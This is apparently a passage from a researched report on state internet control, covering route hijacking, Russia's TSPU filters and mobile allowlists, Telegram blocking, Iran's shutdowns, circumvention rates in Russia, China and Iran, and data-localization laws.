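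Validation checks only the network where a route ends, not the path to it, so an attacker can pass by putting the rightful network's number at the end of a forged path. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which someone used forged documents and a lookalike web domain to pose as a small Indonesian provider and persuaded a multinational carrier to connect them. They then diverted part of the address space of Latin America's own internet registry in bursts of 20, 15 and 5 minutes. A newer kind of record, which lists the providers a network really uses, would have made this much harder. About 0.5% of networks had published one at the start of 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). By July the share had risen to 2.5%.

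Partial checking can also hide a hijack from the networks that do check. A network may reject a false route but still send its traffic through a neighbour that has accepted it. The traffic then goes to the hijacker, while the first network's own routing tables look normal. Chen and colleagues modelled 8.3 billion routes across 77,600 networks and estimated that such a hidden hijack has a 14.1% chance of succeeding. In two months of real routing data, they found 318 incidents that fit the pattern with high confidence, though some of the conflicts they detected looked like sloppy engineering rather than attacks.

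None of this stops a government from blocking services within its own country. *India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) reports that Indian providers blocked Telegram in at least three ways, based on tests by volunteers of OONI, a project that measures censorship. Some providers returned false addresses when users looked up Telegram's domain name, some made connections to Telegram's addresses fail, and some broke off connections just as encryption was starting. RPKI protects users abroad from India's block, but users in India still needed a VPN to reach Telegram.

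### Kherson changes provider

Origin validation also doesn't flag a route when the rightful network buys transit from a different provider. In this way Russia took over the internet in Kherson, a city of 280,000 in southern Ukraine that its troops occupied in the first days of the 2022 invasion.

Internet service across Kherson failed at 16:12 UTC on 30 April. Khersontelecom, the first local provider to return, came back a day later, but its traffic went through Miranda-Media, a provider in Russian-occupied Crimea, and on to the Russian state carrier Rostelecom instead of through its usual Ukrainian transit. Tomé and Belson (2022), in *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine*, report that requests Cloudflare's data centres in Kyiv and Frankfurt had been answering went to Moscow for about three days. On 4 May the Ukrainian links came back and the local providers returned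 to them. A second outage hit on 30 May, and within days every network in the city was either offline or connected through Miranda-Media, according to Madory (2022), in *Rerouting of Kherson follows familiar gameplan*.

Ukrainian officials accused the occupiers of switching the lines. Khersontelecom's owner wrote on Facebook that everything had failed and that he had no choice but to turn on the Crimean circuit himself. Both accounts can be true. A state that controls the territory doesn't have to forge a route announcement if the only working cable leads to its own carrier.

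Russia had rerouted Crimea's internet traffic in the same way in 2014, but more slowly, because it first had to lay a 46-kilometre cable across the Kerch Strait and set up Miranda-Media. The first Crimean providers switched in July, four months after annexation. In September, after the rerouting had begun, the Ukrainian carrier Ukrtelecom reported an armed seizure of its Sevastopol network. Khersontelecom later switched within a day because the cable was already in place.

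The rerouting put Kherson's traffic where Russia could watch and filter it. In January 2023 Russia also began requiring providers in occupied territory to install its surveillance equipment, as Poetranto notes. But the rerouting made the city's connection fragile, because the whole city now depended on one circuit.

### Why Russia put filters inside its providers

At home Russia had the opposite problem of too many routes. China's government planned its internet, three state-owned companies built most of it, and any newcomer has to use their lines. When the Ministry of Public Security launched the filtering system known as the Great Firewall in 1998, it needed to install it in only a few places. Iran has a single main gateway. Russia's mostly private internet, by contrast, had thousands of providers with their own connections by the time the state took an interest.

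Russia first tried to filter traffic through a register of banned sites, which the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept from 2012. Providers had to block these sites but could choose how. *Decentralized Control*, by Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, showed that this could produce large-scale censorship, which researchers had thought prohibitively difficult in a network without central chokepoints. From 2015 the regulator also placed sensors in providers' networks to check their compliance.

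In 2018 the method failed to block Telegram, which spread its servers across big hosting companies and kept changing addresses. Roskomnadzor responded by adding ranges covering about 16 million addresses to the list, according to a summary of the same research by Lantern, which makes software for getting around blocks. Those ranges also held services run by Google and Amazon customers, and the Microsoft Store and the PlayStation Network went down. A service that owns its addresses is easy to block, as India found, but blocking one that uses a hosting company's addresses can also cut off the company's other customers.

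The "sovereign internet" law, signed in May 2019, was the answer to that failure, though officials presented it as protection in case foreign powers cut Russia off. It requires providers to install filtering equipment that the state supplies for free and controls, known by the Russian initials TSPU ("technical means of countering threats"). Providers must also use a national domain name system, so that Roskomnadzor can stop a site's name from leading to the site. The law lets the regulator take over managing networks when it decides there is a threat.

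A TSPU box sits directly in the path of the traffic, so it can drop, delay or alter what passes. Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, tested it from home connections in three Russian cities and found that it could be triggered by the numeric address at the other end, the site's name (which a browser normally sends unencrypted just before an encrypted connection begins), or the fingerprint of QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic. The box also keeps track of each connection and reacts only to those that start inside Russia, which makes it hard to study from abroad.

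Xue and colleagues got round that by exploiting a limit on how many fragments of a split packet a TSPU box holds in its queue. In 2022, while the rollout was still under way, they sent harmless fragmented packets to about four million Russian addresses and found that more than a million, in 650 networks, had a box in front of them. About 70% of the boxes they located were no more than two steps from the user. By August 2023 every connection point at the major providers had the equipment, according to Roskomnadzor statements cited in *Access Denied* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Foundation, the opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded. Small operators can skip the equipment only if they send their traffic through a larger operator that has it.

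Russia has a national firewall, though it is spread across hundreds of places. It took less than three years to build, while China's took decades. In March 2021, when Russia first used the boxes openly, Twitter slowed down in the same way at provider after provider, even though its domains weren't on the public register. These measurements are hard to reconcile with Poetranto's claim that Russia, unlike China, has no nationwide censorship system run by the state.

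### The boxes at work

Russia filters traffic close to users, which gives it more precise control than a border firewall would, but the state has to buy enough capacity for every provider's traffic and add more as traffic grows. Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026) reports a plan to expand TSPU capacity two and a half times by 2030, to 954 terabits per second, for about $186 million. When a TSPU box receives more traffic than it can handle, it switches to a bypass mode and lets everything through. Industry sources told Russian newspapers in early 2026 that blocked services such as WhatsApp then work again temporarily, at unpredictable times.

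Some traffic bypasses the TSPU boxes. In March 2026 Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun convicting providers whose traffic did so. A monitoring centre would try to open a blocked site, usually YouTube, over the provider's network. If the site loaded and the TSPU box had no record of the attempt, the provider was taken to court, and in every case with a recorded verdict it lost and paid a fine. Nobody has established whether these providers bypassed the boxes deliberately to help their customers or through a misconfiguration. Either way, the state owns and runs the filter but still depends on private companies to send traffic through it.

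Russia's second attempt to block Telegram shows how much its equipment had changed since the first. In 2018 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked millions of IP addresses but barely disrupted the service. It announced new restrictions on 10 February 2026, and by late March the app worked in only about one in four attempts, according to monitoring data in Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) reports that availability without a VPN fell to a record low of 5% in the first ten days of April.

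The 5% figure measures the filter's performance rather than the size of Telegram's audience. Telegram's monthly users in Russia fell by only about 1.5% in the first quarter, to just over 94 million, although most of that period came before the hardest blocking. The losses often fell on people the state did not want to cut off. In the second half of March, pro-government channels lost about 40% of their views and opposition channels lost 17%, presumably because readers of banned news already had VPNs. Frontline troops also lost a tool they used to coordinate.

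Blocking the VPNs may have disrupted other services too. On 3 April the apps of Sberbank, VTB and other large banks failed, and turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped taking cards, so staff let passengers through. A technical director at a Russian security company called it "friendly fire" from VPN blocking, and Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, gave the same explanation. Natalya Kaspersky, a software entrepreneur loyal to the Kremlin, publicly agreed, but retracted her statement the same day after talking to the head of Roskomnadzor. The explanation is unproven but plausible. The VPNs that work best imitate ordinary encrypted browsing, so a filter set to catch them will also catch some ordinary browsing.

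States sometimes choose to block traffic even when doing so breaks unrelated sites. In October 2024 Cloudflare began encrypting the site name that Russia's TSPU boxes read. From 5 November the boxes dropped any connection to Cloudflare that used the feature, and thousands of unrelated websites became unreachable in Russia. Roskomnadzor said the feature violated Russian law. Better equipment had let the regulator block more precisely than in 2018, but when encryption hid the site names, it went back to blocking in bulk.

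### From blocking lists to allowlists

The methods described so far block only what is on a list of forbidden traffic, whereas an allowlist blocks everything that hasn't been approved. According to Re: Russia, Roskomnadzor tested this approach in repeated exercises on isolating the Russian internet. Mobile networks have since applied it to their customers for far longer than those exercises lasted.

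Regional shutdowns of mobile internet became common in Russia in mid-2025, and in September the government published its first allowlist of 57 websites that would keep working during them. It included state services, Yandex, online marketplaces and the state-backed messenger Max. By the end of November, operators had used allowlists in 57 regions, and they used them in 43 on an average day that month, according to Re: Russia's *Whitelists For Dark Times* (2025).

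The official reason for the shutdowns is that Ukrainian drones can use mobile networks to navigate, but the timing and location of the early shutdowns fit this explanation poorly. Of 230 regional shutdowns in May and June 2025, only 78 coincided with drone attacks, and by November there were outages on Sakhalin, a Pacific island that no Ukrainian drone can reach.

By summer 2026 the emergency measure had become routine in much of European Russia. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports that only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow and the surrounding regions, ran without restriction in July. Vigo, a developer of network-monitoring tools, calculated the figure from about a billion sessions for the newspaper Kommersant. Because it counts sessions rather than people or hours, a phone that keeps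 reconnecting could appear many times, while someone who has given up on mobile data and waits for Wi-Fi doesn't appear at all. It also excludes fixed lines, where allowlists were not yet the rule.

The share of unrestricted sessions varied widely by region. In the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, only about 12% of sessions were unrestricted at the end of July, and in Bryansk the share had dropped by 71 percentage points in six months. In Moscow and the surrounding region, the share was about 49% and had risen slightly. This pattern fits the drone explanation better than the 2025 shutdowns did. It also fits the explanation that the government has learned how damaging it is to disconnect Moscow.

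### Stricter, and more expensive

In March 2026, mobile internet in central Moscow was out for nearly three weeks. Preliminary estimates put the losses of the city's businesses at about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day, and OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) says the true cost may be several times higher. Even the lower figure is about a third of what Iran's communications minister estimated for a nationwide shutdown, though the two estimates used different methods.

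An allowlist disrupts more legitimate use than a blocking list because any service the censor forgets to include stops working for everyone, and there are far more harmless services to forget than harmful ones. Forgetting to put a site on a blocking list only lets some people read something banned. An allowlist is also stricter, since it blocks a new VPN server or a new mirror of a banned site from the start, while a blocking list lets it through until somebody notices it. People can still get around an allowlist where they can smuggle other traffic through an approved service.

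Being on the list doesn't guarantee access either. The allowlist was supposed to keep Sberbank, the country's largest bank, available during restrictions, but in late July its online service would not load on any of the four big mobile networks, possibly because a modern app connects to many servers and each needs approval. The list's contents also vary by operator and region, and the ministry publishes no full register. Across Russia, mobile data use fell by 22% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from one operator, SberMobile.

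Besides a tighter filter, an allowlist gives the state leverage over all companies, not just the ones officials dislike enough to put on a blocking list. When the security service, the FSB, demanded that several large banks install its interception equipment, those that refused lost their place on the allowlist. In spring 2026 the ministry told big platforms to turn away customers using VPNs or risk losing their place too.

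China shows how much a blocking list can achieve when people have good domestic alternatives. Its firewall stops a great deal at the border but lets through foreign traffic that the censors haven't singled out. People have always been able to get around it, but Re: Russia argues that it works largely through habit, because most people are content with good domestic apps that the state can supervise, and only a determined minority makes the effort to get past it. Russia has tried to create the same conditions by decree. Max, which is modelled on the Chinese app WeChat, has more than 107 million registered users, but many of them use it as little as they can, and some officials reportedly keep a separate phone for it. If Max were as useful as WeChat, the Kremlin would have less need to shut everything else off.

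### Approving people instead of services

Russian operators, who built the allowlist system, have been looking for an alternative to it. This spring Sergey Anokhin, the head of the mobile company VimpelCom, proposed giving full access to any subscriber the operator could confidently identify as a human and not a drone.

Iran went further during its second shutdown of 2026 by making access depend on who the user was. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users. In the first week or two, only journalists and people with the right institutional ties seemed to have a fairly open connection. Mobile operators then introduced "Pro Internet" SIM cards for companies, researchers and others who passed a screening, but these reached only a narrow range of services. A separate scheme, known as "white internet", gave some businesses a connection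 at a fixed place for a limited time, often through a chamber of commerce.

Approving people damages the economy less than approving websites, because an approved exporter or programmer can use whatever obscure foreign service they need. It also ties each connection to a name, which makes monitoring easier. But a person with access can resell it. From the second week of the shutdown, Iranians were trading ready-made connection settings by word of mouth, and Payande suspects that these settings routed traffic through a small number of controlled gateways. A gigabyte cost 4 to 7 million rials, 40 to 70 times the prewar price.

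## How many people get around the controls?

In spring 2026, roughly 40% of Russian adults used a VPN at least occasionally. In China, the usual estimate is that 1–5% of people regularly get past the national firewall. Most Iranian internet users rely on VPNs, but hardly any worked once the government cut the international connection. How many people get around a control depends on the type of control and how much they want what it blocks. Estimates also depend heavily on how researchers count.

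### What a circumvention rate can mean

A circumvention rate can be the share of people who have ever used a tool such as a VPN, the share who use one now, or the share of blocked activity that continues. In a 2025 survey by Russia's Institute of Social Marketing, cited by The Moscow Times (2026), 46% of respondents had used a VPN at least once. In March 2025 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 36% of adults were using one, 20% regularly and 16% sometimes (*Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN*, 2025). As for blocked activity, Antipov (2026) reports in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* that Telegram's daily audience in Russia fell by 49.3% between January and May 2026, so about half of it remained.

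Someone who tried a VPN in 2022 and gave up counts as having used one, even though the blocks now work on them. A current user may turn on a VPN for only ten minutes a week to read one channel, while the block still stops most of what they used to do.

### Counting VPN users in Russia

Levada, which interviews about 1,600 adults in their homes, found that 23% used a VPN in March 2022 (*Internet, social networks and VPN*). The share had hardly changed two years later (*The audience of Internet users, social networks, messengers and VPN services*, 2024), but it rose to 36% in 2025 and, according to Re: Russia, was still 36% in March 2026.

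Other researchers used different methods that spring. The Anti-Corruption Foundation polled people by phone and reported that at least 40% had used a VPN (ACF, 2026). *Worse than drones* (Svetlov and Koneva, 2026) gives results for internet users only, from the independent survey project ExtremeScan. The ZaTelekom project, run by an independent analyst, estimates the number of VPN users from VPN-related searches. Its estimate was up to 66 million, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

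| Estimate | Regularly | Sometimes | Total | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levada, March 2022 | 10% | 13% | 23% | Adults |
| Levada, March 2024 | 11% | 14% | 25% | Adults |
| Levada, March 2025 | 20% | 16% | 36% | Adults |
| Levada, March 2026, in Re: Russia | – | – | 36% | Adults |
| ACF, March 2026 | 13% | 27% | 40% | Poll respondents |
| ExtremeScan, March 2026, in Svetlov and Koneva | – | – | 36% | Internet users |
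| ZaTelekom, April 2026, in CEPA | – | – | Up to about 45% | Population |

Fear of admitting VPN use probably lowers the poll figures. Since mid-2025 Russian law has treated VPN use as an aggravating circumstance in some crimes, and officials have been considering fines for users (Kolomychenko, 2026, *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*). Levada interviewers visit respondents at home and ACF callers have respondents' phone numbers, so neither can promise anonymity very convincingly. In the ACF poll, 5% declined to answer. Re: Russia raises its estimate to 45% or more to allow for insincere answers, but the size of that correction is a judgement.

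Other biases may push the ACF figure up. The foundation is an opposition group and would like to show widespread resistance to censorship. It weighted its sample by gender, age and geography but, unlike Levada, not by education. Educated Russians use VPNs more, so if they were also more willing to talk to pollsters, the ACF total would be too high. However, ACF found fewer regular users than Levada had a year earlier, and its higher total comes entirely from occasional use. Half of its respondents said they had had trouble using a VPN, but only 40% admitted using one. Unless ACF asked only users about trouble, some respondents had concealed their use when answering the earlier question.

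The search-based estimate doesn't rely on people admitting that they use a VPN. But people presumably search for a VPN most when their old one stops working, so a wave of blocking can raise the estimate without adding users. Download counts have the same weakness. Russians downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times from Google Play in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to Meduza (2026). The five most popular apps together had only 7.3 million active users at the end of 2025. Many people keep several VPNs as backups, and one Moscow Times interviewee replaced hers about every six months. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, doesn't know the true number either. Alexei Kozlyuk of the VPN Guild, an industry association, pointed out that if it could track every VPN connection, it could also block them effectively.

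It is therefore hard to tell how much the 2026 crackdown increased VPN use. Levada's figure was the same in March 2026 as a year earlier, but ExtremeScan's rose from 27% of internet users in September 2025 to 36% in March. Use may have dipped between Levada's two surveys and then recovered, or people may have become more reluctant to tell Levada about it. Much of the surge in downloads probably came from existing users replacing tools that no longer worked.

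### How much of Telegram got through

Telegram had about 94 million monthly users in Russia around the time of the 2026 block. Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026) reports that 49% of adults told Levada in late March that they read Telegram channels at least once a week. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026) reports that the figure was 53% a year earlier, and that up to 80% of attempts to open the app were failing during the poll.

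Readers of Telegram thus outnumbered admitted VPN users by 13 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from respondents hiding their VPN use. But some attempts to open Telegram still succeeded without a VPN, and the app has a built-in option to relay traffic through another server, which respondents might not consider a VPN.

By May the block was much tighter. Antipov puts Telegram's daily audience at 40.2 million that month, down from an implied 79 million or so in January. WhatsApp's fell by 43% to 25.6 million, while the state-backed Max grew by 36.6% to 68.6 million. Mobile internet outages caused some of the losses, so these figures overstate the effect of the blocks alone. Neither Telegram nor WhatsApp worked without a VPN by June, so most of Telegram's 40 million daily users must have been using some kind of workaround every day. Forty million is about 28% of Russia's population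 and more than twice ACF's figure for regular VPN use.

Monthly figures give the opposite impression. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that Telegram's monthly users on Android phones rose from 91 million in September 2025 to 114 million a year later. This count includes anyone who used the app at least once in the month, so it doesn't fall when someone who used to check Telegram hourly now manages it only twice a week. The 114 million users on Android alone also equal more than three quarters of Russia's population. Some people may be counted twice, because many Russians now carry one phone for Max and state services and another with a VPN.

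Daily use is more informative than monthly use for judging the block. Measured by daily use, the block had a reach of about 49% and a leakage of about 51% by May. Monthly Android user counts would make it appear to have had no reach.

Older blocks became less effective at the same time. Instagram's daily audience grew by 19% between January and May, to 7.4 million (Jin, 2026, *Популярность заблокированных в России соцсетей выросла*). Russia blocked Instagram in 2022, and the share of adults using it fell from 31% in 2021 to 14% in 2024, according to Levada's surveys. A quarter of adults had a VPN in 2024, so evidently many of them didn't think Instagram was worth the trouble. Once they needed a VPN for Telegram anyway, using Instagram took no extra effort.

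### Why the usual tools failed in Iran

About 82% of internet users in Iran rely on VPNs, according to a trade association report cited by Payande. That is a very high circumvention rate under ordinary filtering, but VPNs were of little help when the state cut the whole connection in 2026.

A VPN sends its traffic over the user's existing line, so a gateway that discards everything except approved traffic stops it from reaching the server abroad, however well the VPN disguises it. Aceto and colleagues conclude that no tool relying on the ordinary connection could work during the January shutdown. In the second cut, the main exceptions were connection settings that Iranians traded on the black market.

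Other apps avoid the local network altogether by passing messages directly from phone to phone over Bluetooth. Messages can travel through a crowd this way, which can help people nearby coordinate, but the apps don't connect them to the internet. One of these apps, Noghteha, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. International traffic had almost stopped by the evening of the 8th, so many of these downloads probably came from before the cut or from outside Iran. Nobody had independently audited Noghteha's security, a serious drawback for protesters whose messages could lead to their arrest.

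A satellite terminal connects to the internet without using an Iranian gateway. Since the 2022 protests, civil rights groups have helped smuggle into Iran about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Iran has about 90 million people, so there is one terminal for every 1,800. If ten people shared each terminal, 500,000 would have access, or about 0.6% of the population.

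The government also jammed the satellite signal, heavily from 11 January. Some areas lost up to 80% of packets (the small pieces in which data travels) at times, while others had little or no trouble. At 80% loss, a sender has to transmit each packet five times on average before it arrives, so a text message may still get through but a video call is unusable.

Even this small number of terminals could matter for getting news out, because one person with a dish can upload videos filmed by a whole neighbourhood. But one terminal per 1,800 people was far too few for people who wanted to read foreign news or run a business.

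Payande reports that a VPN cost less than $2 a month before the war, sometimes as little as 30 cents, and that prices then rose to between 2 and 2.5 times their earlier level. A Starlink kit that sold for about $550 in neighbouring countries sold for up to $2,000 in Iran. Ameri (2026), in *Iran: Internet blackout highlights real toll of censorship*, puts the price at more than $5,000, up from about $1,000. Payande interviewed ten people and Ameri quotes a few residents, so neither figure is a reliable average for a hidden market whose prices probably varied by city and week.

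### Why so few people leave China's internet

People in China have long had access to cheap tools for getting past the country's firewall. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports a field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing that tested what would happen if such tools were free. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive a free circumvention tool for 18 months or to remain in a control group with ordinary censored internet. For the first four months, they also encouraged some students to visit blocked Western news sites, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small rewards. The tools ran through the researchers' system, so the researchers could see which foreign sites the students visited.

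Nearly half of the students given free access to a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship never used it, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*. Without encouragement, fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news. Students encouraged with rewards went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times to an average of 5.6 minutes a week, compared with 12.9 minutes for American subscribers on the newspaper's own site. They kept reading after the rewards stopped. By the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access.

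Because temporary encouragement had a lasting effect, Chen and Yang doubt that fear of punishment had kept students away from foreign news. They think students had underestimated its value until they read some. The students who read it became more critical of the government, but knowledge spread slowly. If a student knew about a censored event from foreign news, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang's model suggests that censorship could survive if many more students had free access, but would be hard to sustain if all of them also received the encouragement.

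The political scientist Margaret Roberts offers a related explanation in her 2018 book *Censored*. She calls the firewall a form of "friction". In testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, she described friction as a tax on information. It makes forbidden material slower or more expensive to reach, and most people then read something else. Determined users can still reach the material, but the government may not need to stop them.

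A survey of Chinese city residents in the book supports Roberts. Only 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those knew that the firewall existed and that people could get past it. Of all respondents, 5% had ever done so, or about one in six of those who knew. Most of the others who knew said that it was too much bother, that they didn't know how or that they had no reason to. The Open Technology Fund, which finances anti-censorship tools, quotes her overall estimate that 1–5% of the population regularly gets past the firewall. That is the best available figure, but it is at least eight years old, and both Chinese VPN rules and the tools have changed since.

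Chen and Yang's results suggest that inconvenience only partly explains why people don't get around the controls. They removed the price and much of the effort, and nearly half the students still weren't interested. Inconvenience deters people most when they don't yet know the value of what is blocked.

Blocking works much less well on services that people already use. Hobbs and Roberts, cited by Chen and Yang, found that demand for circumvention tools rose after China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, and that many of the new users went on to visit other blocked sites for the first time. The same thing has happened in Russia on a far larger scale. Kolomychenko argues that officials expected only a handful of people to evade the blocks, and that this was true until 2022, when they began restricting Instagram and other popular services. More people then learned to use a VPN with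 each new block. This probably explains much of the difference between the estimates of 40% in Russia and 1–5% in China, although those estimates are years apart and Chinese users also have better domestic apps.

Russia is now also trying to make circumvention more expensive. In October 2026 its draft budget included a record 60 billion roubles over three years for filtering traffic, and the digital ministry wanted to charge VPN users much more for mobile internet, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet censorship* (2026). The government had planned an earlier version, a fee on foreign traffic above a set amount, for the spring, but postponed it until after September's parliamentary elections. A fee like this could reduce casual use even if the filters never detect the best-disguised VPNs, and it would affect poorer users most.

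### Who is left behind the block

In Levada's 2024 survey, 30% of Russians who could afford durable goods used a VPN, compared with 10% of those who barely had enough money for food. The age gap was wider, with 45% of people aged 18–24 using one, compared with 8% of those 55 and over. By 2025 use had risen to 45% in the better-off group. It had also grown among the poorest, but to at most 23%. Some of the gap between income groups reflects age and interest, since older people are less likely to be online at all.

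Skill matters most when tools keep breaking. Among the ACF respondents who had trouble with a VPN, about two thirds said that it had stopped working and they had to find another. Andrew Osborn of Reuters reports that younger Russians sometimes help their parents by buying them subscriptions or setting up private VPNs, but many people use whatever works without a VPN.

In Iran, a gigabyte on the black market could cost roughly sixty times as much as one bought through an approved plan. Ameri quotes a source who paid up to 1 million tomans ($12.60–16), a sixteenth of the monthly minimum wage, for a black-market gigabyte. Approved professionals could buy 50 gigabytes of "Internet Pro" for about $11, or 22 cents a gigabyte, according to DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026). Students and many women who supported their families by selling online did not qualify. Those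 who did often still needed a VPN to open Instagram or YouTube.

Possessing a satellite terminal is illegal in Iran, and neighbours can see the dish. Internet Pro, the official alternative, ties each user to a national ID number and a registered phone. A 19-year-old engineering student told DW that she wasn't sure she would accept Internet Pro if someone offered it. She was still buying a VPN on the black market, but many of her friends could no longer afford one.

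## Does keeping data and servers in the country give the state control?

Data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, makes that data easier for the country's own police to obtain. It does not stop foreign governments from obtaining the data if the company holding it is foreign. Many governments have tightened their rules on data leaving the country anyway. Ortiz Freuler cites a sample of 143 countries in which 80% let data leave freely in 2000 and 22% did in 2022.

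### Copies, export bans and local processing

OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) explains that localization rules differ a lot in how much they demand. The mildest require a company to keep a copy of its data in the country but let it store and use other copies elsewhere. Sweden, for example, requires businesses to keep their accounts in the country for seven years. This lets auditors inspect the records but doesn't stop anyone abroad from reading copies of them.

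Bans on moving data abroad often have exceptions. Australia, for example, requires electronic health records to be kept in the country but lets patients and registered health providers open them from overseas. A requirement to process data locally goes further, because the computers that use the data must also be in the country. A country that requires both local storage and local processing for all data in effect bans foreign cloud services that have no servers there.

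A government that only wants access to data may not need the data or servers to be in the country. New Zealand lets companies keep business records abroad if they meet conditions on access and integrity. This works as long as the company cooperates. Localization is mainly useful when a government expects a company not to cooperate.

### Servers and staff within reach

If a server is in the country, police can seize it, and a court can fine or jail the people who run it. Ortiz Freuler adds that servers are expensive, so a company with many of them in a country has more to lose in a dispute with the government. Global Voices Advox points out that most social media companies ask for a court order before handing over data, but Russian authorities can reach data stored in Russia through surveillance equipment or directly on a company's servers.

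A state may gain more control over a company from having its staff in the country than from having its servers there. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by Alexei Navalny's allies from their Russian app stores after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. Russia had fined Google two months earlier for not storing Russians' data in the country, so the threat worked on Google without local data storage.

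But a government first needs some other leverage over the company to get the servers into the country. Russia, China and India each used a different kind.

### Russia blocks LinkedIn and fines the rest

Russia's Law 242-FZ, which President Putin signed in July 2014, requires anyone who collects Russian citizens' personal data to store it in databases in Russia. It took effect in September 2015. *Russia Turns the Switch off on LinkedIn* (Suvorova, 2016) reports that many people thought the law could not be enforced, and that some observers believed the regulator, Roskomnadzor, picked LinkedIn to improve its position in negotiations with other companies.

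LinkedIn was a convenient target. It had just over 6 million registered users in Russia (Fortune, *Russia Starts Blocking LinkedIn Social Network*, 2016), so a block would annoy relatively few people. It also had no Russian office, so Roskomnadzor had little to act on except the connection itself. After a Moscow court upheld the order in November 2016, the large providers cut off the site within about a day. LinkedIn asked for talks, but they failed, and it never moved the data to Russia as the law required.

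Other companies did comply. By August 2021 Roskomnadzor counted almost 600 that stored Russians' data locally, including Apple, Microsoft, Samsung, PayPal and Booking.com, according to The Record's *WhatsApp, Facebook, and Twitter fined for not storing user data inside Russia*. The count is the regulator's own, and at least Apple's inclusion is doubtful, because a Russian court fined it a year later for breaking the same law, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Fines Apple for Breaching Data Storage Rules* (2022) reported.

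The big social networks mostly refused to move Russians' data to Russia, and from 2019 Russia fined them instead of blocking them. The fines were tiny for companies of their size. Facebook paid its first fine of 4 million roubles, while Twitter ignored its own and got another of 17 million ($228,000). Google paid 3 million roubles on time in 2021 but still didn't move the data. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Airbnb, Apple, Google, Pinterest, Twitch face fines in Russia* (2022) put Google's maximum fine as a repeat offender at 18 million roubles, or about €250,000. That is less than a data centre would cost. In October 2023 a Moscow court registered a new case against Google, along with Spotify, Airbnb and nine others, according to Interfax's *Roskomnadzor holds 12 foreign companies liable for refusing to localize Russians' data*.

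Russia did eventually block Facebook and Twitter, in March 2022, but over the war in Ukraine rather than the location of their servers.

The rule has since become stricter. Until July 2025, companies had to use Russian databases when they collected Russians' data. Now they may not use foreign databases at that stage, as Seamless Legal's *Toughening the requirement for localisation of personal data* (2025) explains. But according to the law firm Lidings, the new wording does not directly forbid companies from sending the data abroad afterwards. On that reading, Russian police are sure of a copy, but foreign police may be able to get one too.

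### China gets the keys along with the data

Apple had far more to lose in China, where it makes most of its phones and sells many of them. China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and foreign companies need a local partner to run cloud services there. In February 2018 Apple handed the operation of its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by a provincial government. The accounts hold photos, messages, contacts and backups.

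Apple also moved the encryption keys for those accounts from the United States to China. Before the move, Chinese authorities who wanted the content had to go through the American legal system. Afterward, they could request it under Chinese law. Apple said that it kept control of the keys and had built no back door. But according to a 2021 New York Times investigation, Apple reported handing over the content of Chinese users' accounts in a small number of cases after the change and in none before it.

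This is the most effective form of localization. The data, the keys and the operator are all in China, and Apple kept its customers, so the state got access without the disruption of blocking the service.

### India stops new cards

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India gave payment companies six months to start storing all their payment data only in India. It later explained that they could still process payments abroad if they deleted the data from foreign systems within a day.

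Visa complied. American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard did not satisfy the central bank, and in 2021 it barred each of them from taking on new domestic customers. It lifted the ban on Diners Club in November 2021. Mastercard's ban lasted from 22 July 2021 to 16 June 2022, ending after the central bank was satisfied that the company had complied. The ban on American Express ended in August 2022.

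Existing cards kept working, so shoppers hardly noticed, but with every month of delay Mastercard lost new business to Visa or the Indian network RuPay. India could be this selective because card networks need the central bank's authorization to operate there. Russia had no comparable licence to withhold from a website, so it had to choose between a small fine and a full block.

### What localization costs

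The first economic models came out before most of these rules took effect. In 2014 ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, estimated that rules then proposed or in force would lower output by 0.1% in India, 0.4% in the EU, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. Its economists scored each country's rules, converted the score into lost productivity and put the result into a model of world trade. The scores covered privacy rules as well as localization rules, so the figures overstate what localization alone would cost.

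OECD/WTO used a similar trade model but tried to separate types of rule. It estimated the cost of local storage from a 2022 online survey that 85 companies answered in full. On average, they expected their data management costs to rise by 16% if they had to keep a local copy of data, and by around 55% if transfers abroad were also banned. About 30% said they didn't know.

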